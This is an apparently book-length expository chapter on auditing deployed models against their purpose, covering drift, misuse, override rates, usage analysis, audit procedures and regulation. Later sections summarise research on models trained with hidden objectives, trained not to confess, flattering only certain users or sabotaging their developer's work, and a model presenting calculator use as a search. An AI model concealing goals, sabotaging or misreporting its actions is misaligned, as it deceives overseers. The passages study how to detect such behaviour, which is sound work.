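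OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method that removes the old model's last answer from recent conversations and has a new model write a replacement. Graders then count unwanted behaviours in the replacements to forecast how the new model will behave. After release, OpenAI checks the forecast by running the same graders on real conversations. Because the prompts come from real conversations, they resemble actual use and are harder for a model to recognise as a test. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of the simulated conversations as tests, close to the 5.4% for real ones, whereas it recognised traditional tests almost every time.

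Williams, Sheahan and colleagues report in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that simulating deployment correctly predicted whether a behaviour would become more or less common in 12 of 13 cases where the rate changed by at least half. Predictions based on OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts were right in seven. For GPT-5.4, however, the simulation's forecasts were no better overall than assuming every rate would stay the same, partly because many rates did. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The actual rate was 35.2 per 100,000 turns, 21 times the predicted 1.7.

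These results make the operators' reply stronger than Vishwarupe and colleagues allow, at least for companies that examine what their systems do as well as what users click. But OpenAI's main analysis left out business customers, and it replayed only one answer at a time, so it couldn't show how a user and a model influence each other over a long conversation. OpenAI also doesn't expect the method to measure behaviours rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. Outsiders have to use public conversations instead. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) examines this approach, and OpenAI found that public conversations gave less accurate forecasts.

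The complaints company can replay its recent complaints through the whole drafting system, with the current prompt and customer records. If a fault affects one draft in 2,000, replaying a month's 10,000 complaints should produce about five faulty drafts. If it affects one in 10,000, there is a 37% chance that the replay will produce none.

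## Detecting use outside the stated purpose

The complaints company's written purpose for the model forbids staff from using its score to decide compensation. Suppose a manager in the compensation team finds the score in the customer database, notices that low-scoring customers rarely write again, and starts offering them less money. The model is the same and its predictions are as accurate as before. Tests on its inputs, errors or wording would not detect the change, because only the use of its output is different.

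### Chicago's Strategic Subject List

The Chicago Police Department's list of people at risk of gun violence is unusually well documented publicly, with an outside evaluation and an inspector's report. Replying to the evaluation, the Chicago Police Department (2016) wrote that the model identified people's risk of becoming victims or perpetrators of violence, so that police could design "person-based public safety interventions". One of these, the Custom Notification Program, aimed to connect people at risk with social services.

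The first list, in March 2013, named 426 people. Its model predicted who would be killed next by counting each person's links, through joint arrests, to people who later became homicide victims. Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016), in *Predictions put into practice*, interviewed commanders or their deputies in all 22 police districts and found that headquarters had given them almost no practical direction. Most districts just told officers to make contact with the people listed, and only one offered a formal programme of help.

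Over the next year, people on the list were no less likely to be shot or killed than similar people who weren't on it, but they were 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting. The department told the researchers that officers looked through the list for suspects after a shooting, although the list was a prediction of who might be killed.

The arrest figure is weak evidence by itself. It rests on nine arrests against five in the comparison group. The researchers tested five outcomes, and the figure's p-value of about 1.4% narrowly fails a Bonferroni correction for that many tests. The department's account of how officers used the list is better evidence.

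The list then grew, and 399,412 people had a score by July 2018, according to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department’s Predictive Risk Models* (2020). District commanders could also use the score to help choose people for a programme of tougher prosecution, and from March 2015 officers wrote it into arrest reports. The notifications offered help, but people who received one could face harsher charges if police arrested them again.

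The county sheriff's office had an agreement to use the scores, prosecutors sometimes received them with other records, and briefings to the mayor's office sometimes mentioned them, although senior staff told the inspectors that no outside agency had access. Anyone who could read an arrest report could also see the scores. Every sworn officer in the department had access, and nobody monitored how they used it.

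The department's written directives for the prosecution programme mentioned the score, so somebody had authorised that use and it was not drift. But a bureau chief and several district commanders believed that the model was only for the Custom Notification Program, and an auditor who relied on them would have missed its other uses.

In Chicago, too, the model's quality was in doubt as well as its use. The department went through six versions, and the inspectors considered the scores unreliable, partly because nobody updated them between August 2016 and January 2019. During that period, a stability index comparing each person's score with the previous month's would have stayed at exactly zero, however police and prosecutors used the scores. The department ended the programme in November 2019.

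### Comparing the inventory with the access logs

The inspectors recommended that the department list every outside body with access to its predictions, including indirect access through documents such as arrest reports. Many organisations keep a *model inventory*, which records each model's owner and approved uses. An inventory contains only what people have declared, so the complaints company should compare it each month with its access logs, which record who has read the scores.

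| Reader of the score | Approved use in the inventory | Scores read last month | What the company should find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-track queue | Ordering complaints | 10,000 | Nothing further |
| Compensation team | None | 2,300 | Whether the score affects payments |
| Data warehouse | Monthly reports | 10,000 | Who reads the copy |
| Branch managers' screen | Checking waiting times | 0 | Whether managers now get the score another way |

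The logs should also show who each request is about. The written purpose covers personal customers, so a single request about a business is enough to establish use outside that purpose, without a statistical test.

Copies of a score are harder to track. Once the score reaches the data warehouse, the model's log shows only one approved reader, even if 40 spreadsheets and a payments program depend on the score. Engineers can search the warehouse's query records and the company's code for the name of the score's column. This search won't find a score that someone has typed into an email, and Chicago's scores spread in roughly that way through arrest reports.

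The company can also check whether the score is affecting decisions that shouldn't depend on it. Suppose customers who score just under 0.30 receive £40 in compensation on average, and those who score just over it receive £65. Their complaints should be almost alike, so the sudden jump suggests that somebody is using 0.30 as a cut-off. The fast track may also cause a jump at the score where priority begins, so the company should look for jumps at other scores. This check will miss a manager who reduces payments gradually as scores fall.

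### When advice becomes a decision

Even when the right department uses a tool, its use can go beyond the stated purpose if staff stop exercising judgement. American insurers have been accused of letting this happen with a tool that predicts the care patients will need after leaving hospital. The tool comes from NaviHealth, a company UnitedHealth bought in 2020. In a statement quoted by Ross and Herman in STAT, NaviHealth called the tool a guide for carers and denied using it to decide what insurance would cover.

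*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, examined denials of post-acute care. UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for this care rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022, according to Fierce Healthcare's *UnitedHealth, CVS and Humana increasingly deploy AI and deny post-acute care claims*, which also quotes the company's reply that the Senate report mischaracterised its practices. Potter (2026) reports in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* that a lawsuit over the tool has survived a major challenge and forced the company to hand over internal information, but the lawsuit's claims are still allegations.

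A doubled denial rate is a good reason to investigate, but a change in the claims or in staff policy could also cause it. The *override rate*, the share of cases in which staff decide against the model's suggestion, would be more direct evidence, though it also needs careful interpretation. Suppose an insurer's tool suggests when each patient's care should end, and the override rate falls from 12.5% to 6.5%.

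| | Suggestions that are wrong | Wrong ones staff override | Right ones staff override | Override rate | Wrong dates that stand, per 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At launch | 10% | 80% | 5% | 12.5% | 20 |
| Later, if the tool has improved | 2% | 80% | 5% | 6.5% | 4 |
| Later, if staff check less | 10% | 29% | 4% | 6.5% | 71 |

The same fall can therefore accompany a large improvement or a serious decline. To tell them apart, the insurer could give a random sample of cases to clinicians who can't see the tool's suggestions, then check how often staff corrected the suggestions these clinicians disagreed with. Measuring the time staff spend on each case is cheaper and can also provide a clue. If that time drops from six minutes to 20 seconds, staff have probably stopped reading the files.

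A rise in overrides can mean the tool has got worse or someone has started using it for patients it was never meant for, so the insurer should calculate the override rate separately for each department and type of patient. This requires its software to store the tool's suggestion and the final decision separately. If the software applies suggestions without asking anyone, there will be no overrides, and a manager could mistake that for perfect agreement.

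### Finding out what people use a language model for

An access log for a general-purpose language model shows who used it and when, but the same account might ask for a recipe and then for legal advice. Someone has to analyse the conversations, which are private and far too numerous to read. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe Anthropic's system for doing this with language models:

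1. A model answers a question about each conversation, such as what the user asked for, and leaves out private information.
2. Software turns each answer into a list of numbers, so that answers with similar meanings have similar numbers, and sorts them into groups.
3. Clio discards any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
4. A model reads samples from each remaining group and writes a title and summary, again without private details.
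5. A model checks the summaries and removes any group whose summary still contains private information.
6. Clio arranges the groups from broad to narrow, and analysts explore them on a map.

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics they knew. It reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so a much smaller company could afford something similar.

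In a million conversations from Claude's free and Pro plans, the largest category was web and mobile app development, at just over 10%, and writing, research and education were also common. Clio also found uses that few people would have thought to look for, such as interpreting dreams and running fantasy role-playing games. Grouping conversations exposed some abuse that no single conversation would have revealed. Many accounts were asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No individual request broke Anthropic's rules, but the company found that the accounts were working together and removed them.

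In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) started with fixed categories instead. They sampled one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations between May 2024 and June 2025, and no researcher read the messages. Software removed personal details, and a model then assigned each message to one of 24 categories, which the researchers combined into seven topics. The model also saw up to ten earlier messages, because a request such as "10 more" can't be understood on its own.

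| Topic | July 2024 | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance | 29% | 29% |
| Writing | 36% | 24% |
| Seeking information | 14% | 24% |
| Technical help | 12% | 5% |
| Images and other media | 2% | 7% |

The share of ChatGPT messages unrelated to work rose from 53% in June 2024 to 73% in June 2025, mainly because existing users changed their habits. Work messages also more than tripled in that time, from 213 million to 716 million a day. A manager who saw only the percentages might wrongly conclude that people were using ChatGPT less for work.

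Clio's approach is suited to finding uses nobody expected, but its groups can overlap and may differ between runs. Fixed categories make it easier to measure a trend, as long as the classifier and its instructions stay the same. An organisation could use Clio's approach to discover a new use and then add a fixed category to track it.

### Newer results

OpenAI now publishes regular updates. Its *Signals individual data* (2026) covers messages up to September 2026 from accounts that individuals manage. It leaves out organisations' accounts and the coding agent Codex, so it probably understates business and technical use. *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work* (2026), also from OpenAI, reports that images and other media reached 7.8% of messages after the company released a new image tool in April. OpenAI's *2026Q1 update* (2026) reports that health-related documentation was among the fastest-growing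 work tasks in the first quarter of the year.

Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) replaced the seven-day samples of earlier reports with continuous sampling. Personal use made up about 35% of conversations on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends. On 14 April, the day before the American tax deadline, questions about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May. Anyone who compared a Friday with a Saturday, or April with May, could mistake these weekly and seasonal changes for drift. A baseline therefore has to cover the same days of the week as the period being checked and, where possible, the same season.

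### Topics and intentions

Suppose a landlord asks a language model to list the tenants who are more than a month behind with their rent. The landlord may want to offer them payment plans or evict them, and the conversation could be identical in both cases. A classifier can identify the topic from the words, but can't reliably identify the landlord's intention.

Chatterji and colleagues acknowledge that they never directly observe what users intended. Their classifier's guesses correlate highly with people's guesses, but people can also misjudge intent. Tamkin and colleagues note that users may misstate their aims or spread a harmful task across several models, and that Clio can't track what users do after the conversation ends.

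Topics are also an unreliable guide to who is using a model. Anthropic linked survey answers from about 9,700 people to samples of their sessions. Managers were 23% of the respondents, but management tasks made up only 4% of sessions, probably because managers use Claude for other things. The survey doesn't represent all users, so part of the gap may come from who chose to answer.

Agent sessions contain even less evidence of what the user intends. In Anthropic's data, the median chat that produced a blog post or article had 13 rounds of discussion, while the median Claude Code session that produced one had a single human prompt. An organisation that needs to know why people use a model will usually have to ask them or check what happened to the output. The complaints company, for example, could trace 50 summaries that staff asked for and find out which decisions they affected.

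### Privacy and detail

Clio's minimum group sizes protect people by hiding rare uses, but those uses may matter most. Suppose three people in debt collection ask the complaints company's language model about 40 customers a month to decide whom to take to court. If the company discards groups of fewer than 50 conversations, it will never see this use. If it lowers the limit to 10, the group will appear, but everyone may be able to tell which three colleagues it describes.

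A larger sample helps in some cases. A use that occurs once in 10,000 conversations should appear about ten times in a sample of 100,000 and a hundred times in a million. It will still disappear if all hundred come from a few accounts.

Tamkin and colleagues audited a Clio run on 5,000 conversations and found no private information in the final output, though they give no formal guarantee of privacy. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) has since described attacks that extract private information from such summaries.

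Anthropic handles the trade-off by applying all of Clio's protections for general research but relaxing some for safety investigations. Those investigations drop the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace results to accounts. The company doesn't automatically ban users because of the group their conversations fall into, since an innocent user's conversation may resemble the others. The complaints company could similarly use anonymous totals for routine monitoring and require a written reason before anyone looks at named records.

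### When a product has no narrow purpose

The rise in non-work messages would be drift in a tool for drafting business letters, but not in ChatGPT, which people may use for almost anything. Developers of such products usually publish a list of prohibited uses instead of a stated purpose, which makes some violations clear. For instance, before the 2024 American elections, Anthropic used Clio to find people generating campaign material, which its policy forbids.

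Even explicit prohibitions are hard to apply. Anthropic's safety classifiers wrongly flagged people who wanted help with their CVs, possibly because CVs contain the personal details that also appear in attempts to track someone. They also wrongly flagged the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures. Analysts found these mistakes by looking for groups that the classifiers often flagged but a second model rated as harmless, though this method could miss mistakes that both models make.

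A list of prohibitions also doesn't cover uses that nobody has forbidden or tested. Health-related documentation may be acceptable, but a model's good record of drafting emails doesn't show that it can write patient notes safely. If such a use grows, the developer can test it without first deciding whether it is misuse.

An organisation that deploys a general model can set a narrower purpose than the developer did. The complaints company, for example, deployed a language model only to draft replies. Suppose the logs show that staff have begun using it to translate the replies for customers who read little English. This helps people the company wants to reach, but nobody has tested the translations, and a wrong date in one could cause a customer to lose their home. The director could have a translator check 200 of them and then either add translation to the written purpose or tell staff to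 stop using the model for it.

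## How an audit tests a deployed model against its purpose

The director learned about the translations because somebody checked the logs. Logs alone wouldn't show that some letters never reached the complaints model, or that the staff who review its results had changed what they count as danger. Finding such problems takes several kinds of evidence, and in most companies nobody sees all of it, but auditors can bring it together.

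### A procedure designed for use before launch

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) sets out a detailed procedure for audits by a company's own staff. The procedure, called SMACTR after its five stages, takes many of its methods from aerospace, medicine and finance.

| Stage | What auditors do | What this could produce at the complaints company |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Review the intended use and whom it might harm | An agreed purpose, and a list of customers whom a delay could hurt |
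| Mapping | Find out who built each part, interview them and list possible failures | A diagram from complaint to reply, with a name at each step |
| Artifact collection | Gather the documents and note any that are missing | Test results, the model card and old versions of the purpose |
| Testing | Try inputs likely to cause failures, then rate each risk by likelihood and severity | Scores for calmly worded complaints about serious danger |
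| Reflection | Compare the results with expectations and agree repairs with the engineers | A report, a repair plan and a file of past decisions |

Raji and colleagues designed the SMACTR audit for companies to use before launch, to measure a product against the company's own ethical principles. In one of their hypothetical cases, a client wants a tool for screening reports of child abuse. A missed case could lead to a child's death and a false alarm could break up a family, so the client might cancel the project after the audit. Cancelling is much harder after launch, when staff already depend on the tool.

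Auditors of a deployed model can see what has happened to real people, but the system may change while they work. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) therefore argues for continuous auditing, in which auditors treat each criterion as a constraint and keep estimating the risk that the system is violating it.

Suppose the complaints company's quarterly calls find 24 customers in danger among 900 in the ordinary queue. That is 2.7%, above the 2% limit. If every possible rate seemed equally likely before the calls, there is now about a 93% chance that the true rate is over the limit. The company could decide in advance to investigate when this chance reaches 80% and suspend the model when it reaches 99%, instead of treating every narrow failure alike.

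Vadlamani and colleagues propose a research direction and don't report a trial on a live system. Their approach also depends on someone first choosing the right constraint.

### An audit of the complaints model

Suppose the company's board hires two outside auditors 18 months after launch. They first collect every version of the model's written purpose and agree with the board that the audit will cover the model, the software around it and the people who act on its scores. If the company had never written a testable purpose, the directors would need to write one before they see any results.

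The auditors next trace the purpose to the target and the data. Software other than the model may also affect who gets help, so they can start from the system's output and work backwards. Bekavac and Mayer (2026) did this in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, using the published code of the social network's recommendation system. They started from the timeline that users see and traced each decision back to the code and data behind it. They also checked whether the live system could reach each piece of code. The release had about 615,000 lines, some of them left over from 2023, and without this check they would have mistaken 36 references in unused code for gaps in the current system.

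At the complaints company, the auditors work backwards from the list that the fast-track team opens each morning. They notice that its order doesn't match the model's scores. At the legal department's request, an engineer had added a rule that moves up any complaint mentioning a lawyer. Tests of the model alone would have missed this. The auditors then trace the scores back to the supervisors' escalations, and ask who decided that these could be used as a measure of danger and on what evidence. They can also apply the *Playbook*'s test, which compares people who have the same score.

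Auditors copy logs and outcomes directly from the databases and choose their own samples, because a manager might select only the files that are in good order. They also compare the model's log with independent records. Suppose the post room and the web form registered 30,000 complaints last quarter, but the model scored only 28,800. The other 1,200 were letters that the scanner couldn't read. The company's daily check for complete text had stayed above 99.5% because it counted only complaints that reached the model.

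The quality manager reviewed 600 fast-track cases last quarter and reported that 22% of the customers were in danger, just above the required 20%. To check this independently, the auditors draw 150 of these cases at random and give them to two reviewers, who can't see the model's scores or the earlier judgements. The reviewers apply the written definition separately, then discuss the cases they disagree on.

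The quality staff counted 33 of these 150 customers as in danger, but the new reviewers count 18, or 12%. The true rate is plausibly between about 8% and 18%, so the fast track is very probably failing its criterion. Most of the cases the new reviewers reject involve customers who threatened to sue.

The auditors also write 40 pairs of test complaints. Both complaints in a pair describe the same danger, but one is calm and the other mentions a lawyer. If the system usually ranks the calm one thousands of places lower, the auditors have direct evidence that it is ranking complaints by something other than danger.

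People rarely write down what they all take for granted, so the auditors also interview those who built the model and those who use it. Raji and colleagues recommend interviews with planned questions and room to follow up, and advise auditors to look for whatever the metrics leave out. They also borrow from safety engineering the idea that decisions that each make sense locally can combine to cause a failure. The legal department wanted to avoid lawsuits, the engineer was carrying out a simple request, and the quality staff wanted a definition they could apply quickly. Together, their decisions pushed calm customers down the queue, though none of them had decided to do that.

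It helps to ask different people the same question separately, such as what a score of 0.9 means. The data scientist may say it means a supervisor will probably escalate the complaint, while someone on the fast-track team may say it means the customer is in danger.

The auditors use interviews, access logs and the model inventory to compare the model's actual use with its permitted use. In an interview, a team leader might mention that managers look at the score on a colleague's screen before approving compensation, which no log would record.

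When the auditors report, they give the evidence for each finding and propose a way to check the repair.

| Finding | Likelihood | Severity | Repair | How the auditors will check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreadable letters get no score | 4% of complaints | High | Staff read and score them by hand | Compare complaints received with complaints scored |
| A rule favours complaints that mention a lawyer | Every day | High | Remove the rule, or have the director amend the purpose | Repeat the test with new pairs of complaints |
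| Quality staff count legal threats as danger | About one reviewed case in ten | Medium | Retrain the staff with worked examples | Repeat the independent review |

Three months later, the auditors return to check the repairs. They use new cases, because the company might have fixed only the examples in the report. They also need a larger sample. If 30 of another 150 customers were in danger, the result would be exactly 20%, but the true rate could be from about 14% to 27%. If 144 of 600 were in danger, or 24%, the range would narrow to about 21% to 28%, and the auditors could be fairly confident that the fast track was meeting its criterion.

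### What American bank supervisors expect

American banks have long had official guidance on similar reviews. Supervisors issued the best-known version, SR 11-7, in 2011 and replaced it with SR 26-2 on 17 April 2026, as the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) explains. Five ideas in the full text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, matter most for detecting drift from purpose.

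- *Statement of purpose.* Developers generally begin with a clear statement, which then guides their choice of data, methods and tests.
- *Conceptual soundness.* Reviewers examine the model's design, including its assumptions, its data and the judgements behind them. At the complaints company, they would ask why anyone thought escalation could represent danger.
- *Outcomes analysis.* Reviewers compare the model's output with what happened in the world, in light of the model's objectives and its business use.
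- *Ongoing monitoring.* Staff check whether the model still performs as expected when products, customers or markets change.
- *Effective challenge.* Objective experts criticise the model throughout its life. They need enough knowledge to find faults, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organisation to get something changed.

A review of conceptual soundness is more likely than outcomes analysis to expose a wrong target. The supervisors also write that using a model beyond its intended purpose adds risk, and that it is sound practice to consider further analysis before extending its use.

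Banks don't have to follow this guidance. It states that failure to comply "will not result in supervisory criticism", although supervisors can still act if poor model management leads to a violation of law or to unsafe practices. Supervisors expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency supervises national banks. Its guidance, *Model Risk Management* (2026), doesn't cover generative or agentic AI. If a bank ran the complaints company's systems, the guidance would cover the model that ranks complaints but not the language model that drafts replies. The bank would have to use its own risk management practices to choose controls for the drafts. According to the guidance, the agencies plan to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI.

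The supervisors also define model risk as the potential for adverse *financial* consequences, so a model that leaves customers in danger without costing the bank money could seem low-risk. A bank with a broader purpose for its model would have to write that purpose down and ask its reviewers to test the model against it.

### What the EU AI Act requires, and when

The European Union's AI Act attaches legal duties to a system's purpose. EU lawmakers amended the Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) contains the amended definitions, which are well suited to auditing.

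A system's *intended purpose* is the use its provider intends for it, including the specific context and conditions. The provider is roughly whoever develops the system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. An auditor can find the purpose in the instructions, technical documents and sales material, so a vendor can't easily advertise one use and test for another. *Performance* is the system's ability to achieve its intended purpose, so high accuracy doesn't by itself show good performance.

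A *substantial modification* is a change to a system after launch that the provider didn't plan for in its original assessment. The change must also affect the system's compliance with the rules for high-risk systems, or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed it. Suppose a lender builds a model to decide who gets a car loan, and later adapts it to decide who may rent a flat. If the lender didn't plan for this in its original assessment, it has probably made a substantial modification. If borrowers' circumstances change while the software stays the same, nobody has modified the system, even if its predictions become much worse.

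*Post-market monitoring* covers that second situation. Under Article 72, providers of high-risk systems must actively collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime to judge whether it still complies. They must also have a written monitoring plan. The European Commission was due to adopt a binding template for these plans by 2 February 2026, but the Omnibus replaced that requirement with one to issue guidance that includes a template by 2 September 2027.

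The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* confirms the new dates.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, and the first bans on certain practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Act in general, apart from the parts that lawmakers postponed |
| 2 December 2027 | Main rules for high-risk systems in listed areas, such as credit scoring and hiring |
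| 2 August 2028 | The same rules for high-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices |

The monitoring duty in Article 72 has little practical effect before December 2027. The article was not postponed, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying those systems don't apply until the last two dates.

The rules cover a high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly, although systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private lender could therefore launch a credit model in 2026, never change it, and stay outside the rules while its customers become less and less like the people in the training data.

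The monitoring duty probably would not apply to the complaints model, because the list of high-risk uses includes sorting emergency calls but not sorting complaints to a company.

### When an audit measures something else

A law can require an independent audit of a model without requiring anyone to test the model against its purpose. New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* covers software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. According to Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection*, it was one of the first laws in the world to mandate an independent audit of algorithms for bias. Employers must also tell applicants that they are using such software.

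The main figure in these audits is the *impact ratio*:

impact ratio = selection rate for a group / selection rate for the group with the highest rate

Suppose a tool recommends 200 of 1,000 men and 150 of 1,000 women for interview. The selection rates are 20% and 15%, so the impact ratio for women is 0.75. This may be a sign of discrimination and deserves investigation.

The employer bought the tool to find people who would do the job well. A lottery would give an impact ratio close to 1 but be useless for that purpose. A tool can also get worse without affecting the ratio. The share of recommended people who pass their probation could fall from 80% to 60% among both men and women while the tool selects the same proportion of each group as before, so the auditor would report the same result every year.

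The law is about discrimination, so it would be unfair to call this a flaw in it. But a manager may read "independently audited" on a vendor's website and assume that somebody has checked whether the tool works.

The city has also struggled to enforce the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, the city agency responsible for enforcement. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the handling of complaints and the accuracy of compliance reviews. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff looked at 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, whereas the agency had found one. Although these violations are unproven,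 the gap is too large to be explained by a few borderline cases.

The agency had particular trouble when employers didn't disclose that they used AI or didn't publish an audit, according to the Comptroller's statement, which the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted. An applicant who doesn't know that software rejected them has little reason to complain. In *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, Timko and Schmidt report that the agency has committed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

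### Searching for a hidden objective

The auditors of the complaints model could read its target in a document, but a language model can pick up an objective that nobody wrote down. Its training may also teach it not to reveal it. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) describes a blind experiment that tested whether auditors could still uncover such an objective.

One group of researchers trained a model to have a concealed objective, a form of reward hacking. Four other teams then investigated the model without knowing what the first group had done. Because the first group knew the answer, it could check whether the auditors were right, which is impossible in an ordinary audit. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective.

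This result shows that such audits can succeed, but four teams are far too few to estimate how often. The same people also can't repeat the audit, because they know the answer after the first attempt. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* addresses both problems by giving the same model to AI agents, which can repeat the audit many times without knowledge of earlier attempts.

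A single agent found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts. Agents often fixed on an early idea and stopped looking for others. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

The repeated runs also showed that two tools were key to success: interpretability software, which examines activity inside a model, and a search tool that let the agents look through the training data by meaning. The search probably helped because a model may avoid talking about its objective, while the documents that taught it the objective are still in the training set. Human auditors might depend less on such a search. Anthropic warns that its agents sometimes fail in ways that people wouldn't, for instance by losing track of a long investigation. The researchers also developed and tested the agents on the same model, so the success rates may be too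 high for other models.

Training data would also help an auditor examine the complaints company's drafts. If the supplier had fine-tuned the model on replies that customers rated highly, an auditor with only the drafts might notice that they had become more reassuring. An auditor who could also search the training examples might find thousands of cheerful letters and almost none that asked about rent.

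### How well automated auditors do

Sheshadri and colleagues tested an automated auditor on 56 models. They gave each model one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or making up citations, and trained it not to confess. The auditor, an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour at the end of each run.

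| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Conversation, plus a second model that wrote many varied passages for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| Conversation, plus summaries from another automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Conversation, plus a tool that altered the target's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

These rates are based on lenient scoring, which counted an agent as successful if any of its ten guesses was right. A company that received such a list would still have to check all ten.

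Extra tools often made the agent worse at auditing. The tool meant to increase honesty led models to report faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on these. Agents given summaries from another auditor put less effort into exploring for themselves. A human auditor who starts by reading last year's report could easily do the same.

Success also depended heavily on how a model had learned its behaviour. The average success rate was 51.3% for the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents describing the behaviour, and 22.2% for the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and then had stronger training against confessing. Tools that examined the models' internal activity helped with the easiest group but tended to reduce success when the training against confessing was stronger. A supplier that reports its auditing tool finds 90% of hidden behaviours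 should therefore explain how it trained the models in the test.

Some behaviours appear only with certain users. One set of models gave purely positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treated everybody else normally. Ordinary conversation rarely exposed this. The auditing agent did much better with a tool that made the model write the user's side of the conversation, because the model then invented users who worked at Anthropic. With this clue, the agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

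In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) compared an automated auditor working alone with one working alongside a person. They trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work and included two harmless models for comparison. The automated auditor produced about 2,100 transcripts for each model, along with average scores and a summary. From these, it clearly flagged only one of the three saboteurs. A human researcher then had two hours with the results and classified all five models correctly.

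The automated auditor's files contained the evidence against the other two sabotaging models. The auditor had usually scored individual transcripts correctly, but the worst cases disappeared when it averaged thousands of scores, partly because even harmless models behaved oddly at times. The researcher found these cases by reading the transcripts with the highest scores. The complaints company could do the same with its drafts. If 20 out of 10,000 drafts told customers in danger to wait, the average quality score would hardly change, but someone who read the 50 drafts with the worst scores might find several of them.

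This test was easy in one respect, because the researchers hadn't trained the sabotaging models to avoid detection. It also covered only five models and used one human auditor. Tossing a coin for each model would get all five right about once in 32 tries.

### Access, cost and independence

Auditors can find only what their access allows. Vadlamani and colleagues list the usual arrangements.

| Auditor | Usual access | What they might miss at the complaints company |
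|---|---|---|
| The company's own team | Everything, including training data | Assumptions that they share with the builders |
| Trusted outside auditors | Documents and controlled tests | Anything that the company doesn't think to show them |
| Regulators | Documents and logs, sometimes everything | Systems that nobody has told them about |
| Outside researchers and campaigners | Inputs and outputs | The reasons behind the behaviour they see |
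| Users | Their own cases | What happens to everyone else |

Publishing the code gives outsiders only a partial view of the system. Bekavac and Mayer sorted the parts of X's system into four classes. In the first, outsiders can see both the logic and the numbers it uses. In the second, they can see the logic but not the numbers used in the live system. For example, the code multiplies the scores of posts from accounts a user doesn't follow by 0.75, but X can set a different figure in the live system. In the third, they can see only that the code calls another service, such as X's language model, Grok. In the fourth, they can see only a name.

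Bekavac and Mayer found 13 places where the live system depended on something missing from the release. The parts that filter and rank posts matter most, but they were mostly in the third and fourth classes, about which outsiders could learn the least. Outsiders also can't confirm that the live system runs the published code.

Regulators will have more power under the AI Act. For high-risk systems, authorities can get full access to the documentation and the provider's training and testing data sets, as far as they need it for their work. They can demand the source code only if they need it to judge compliance and other methods have failed or proved insufficient. Starting with the data is reasonable when checking for drift from purpose, since an auditor could find the complaints company's wrong target in its training labels within minutes and might never find it in the source code. But the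 provider's data sets wouldn't show what later happened to customers, so an authority would also need outcome records from whoever uses the system.

Most of the cost is people's time. If reviewing a case takes 15 minutes, the two reviewers at the complaints company spend 75 hours on the first 150 cases and 300 hours on the 600 cases in the follow-up. If one reviewer judged every case and the second judged only a random fifth, the follow-up would take 180 hours and still show whether they applied the definition differently. Automated auditors can reduce the reading further, but Treutlein and colleagues' experiment suggests that companies should keep some of the budget for a person to read the worst cases.

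An outside auditor may not be independent, because a firm that wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. Raji and colleagues acknowledge that internal auditors share an interest with the organisation they examine, and warn that an audit can turn into reputation management. But internal staff usually have better access, so a company could have its own team collect the evidence and an outsider choose the samples and judge the results.

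The board should hire the auditors, receive their full report at the same time as the director of customer care, and decide for itself when to bring them back. The director wrote the complaints model's purpose, runs the fast track and would look bad if it failed. If the auditors reported only to the director, nobody else might learn that the true share of customers in danger was nearer 12% than 22%.

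## Why warnings fail to change decisions after launch

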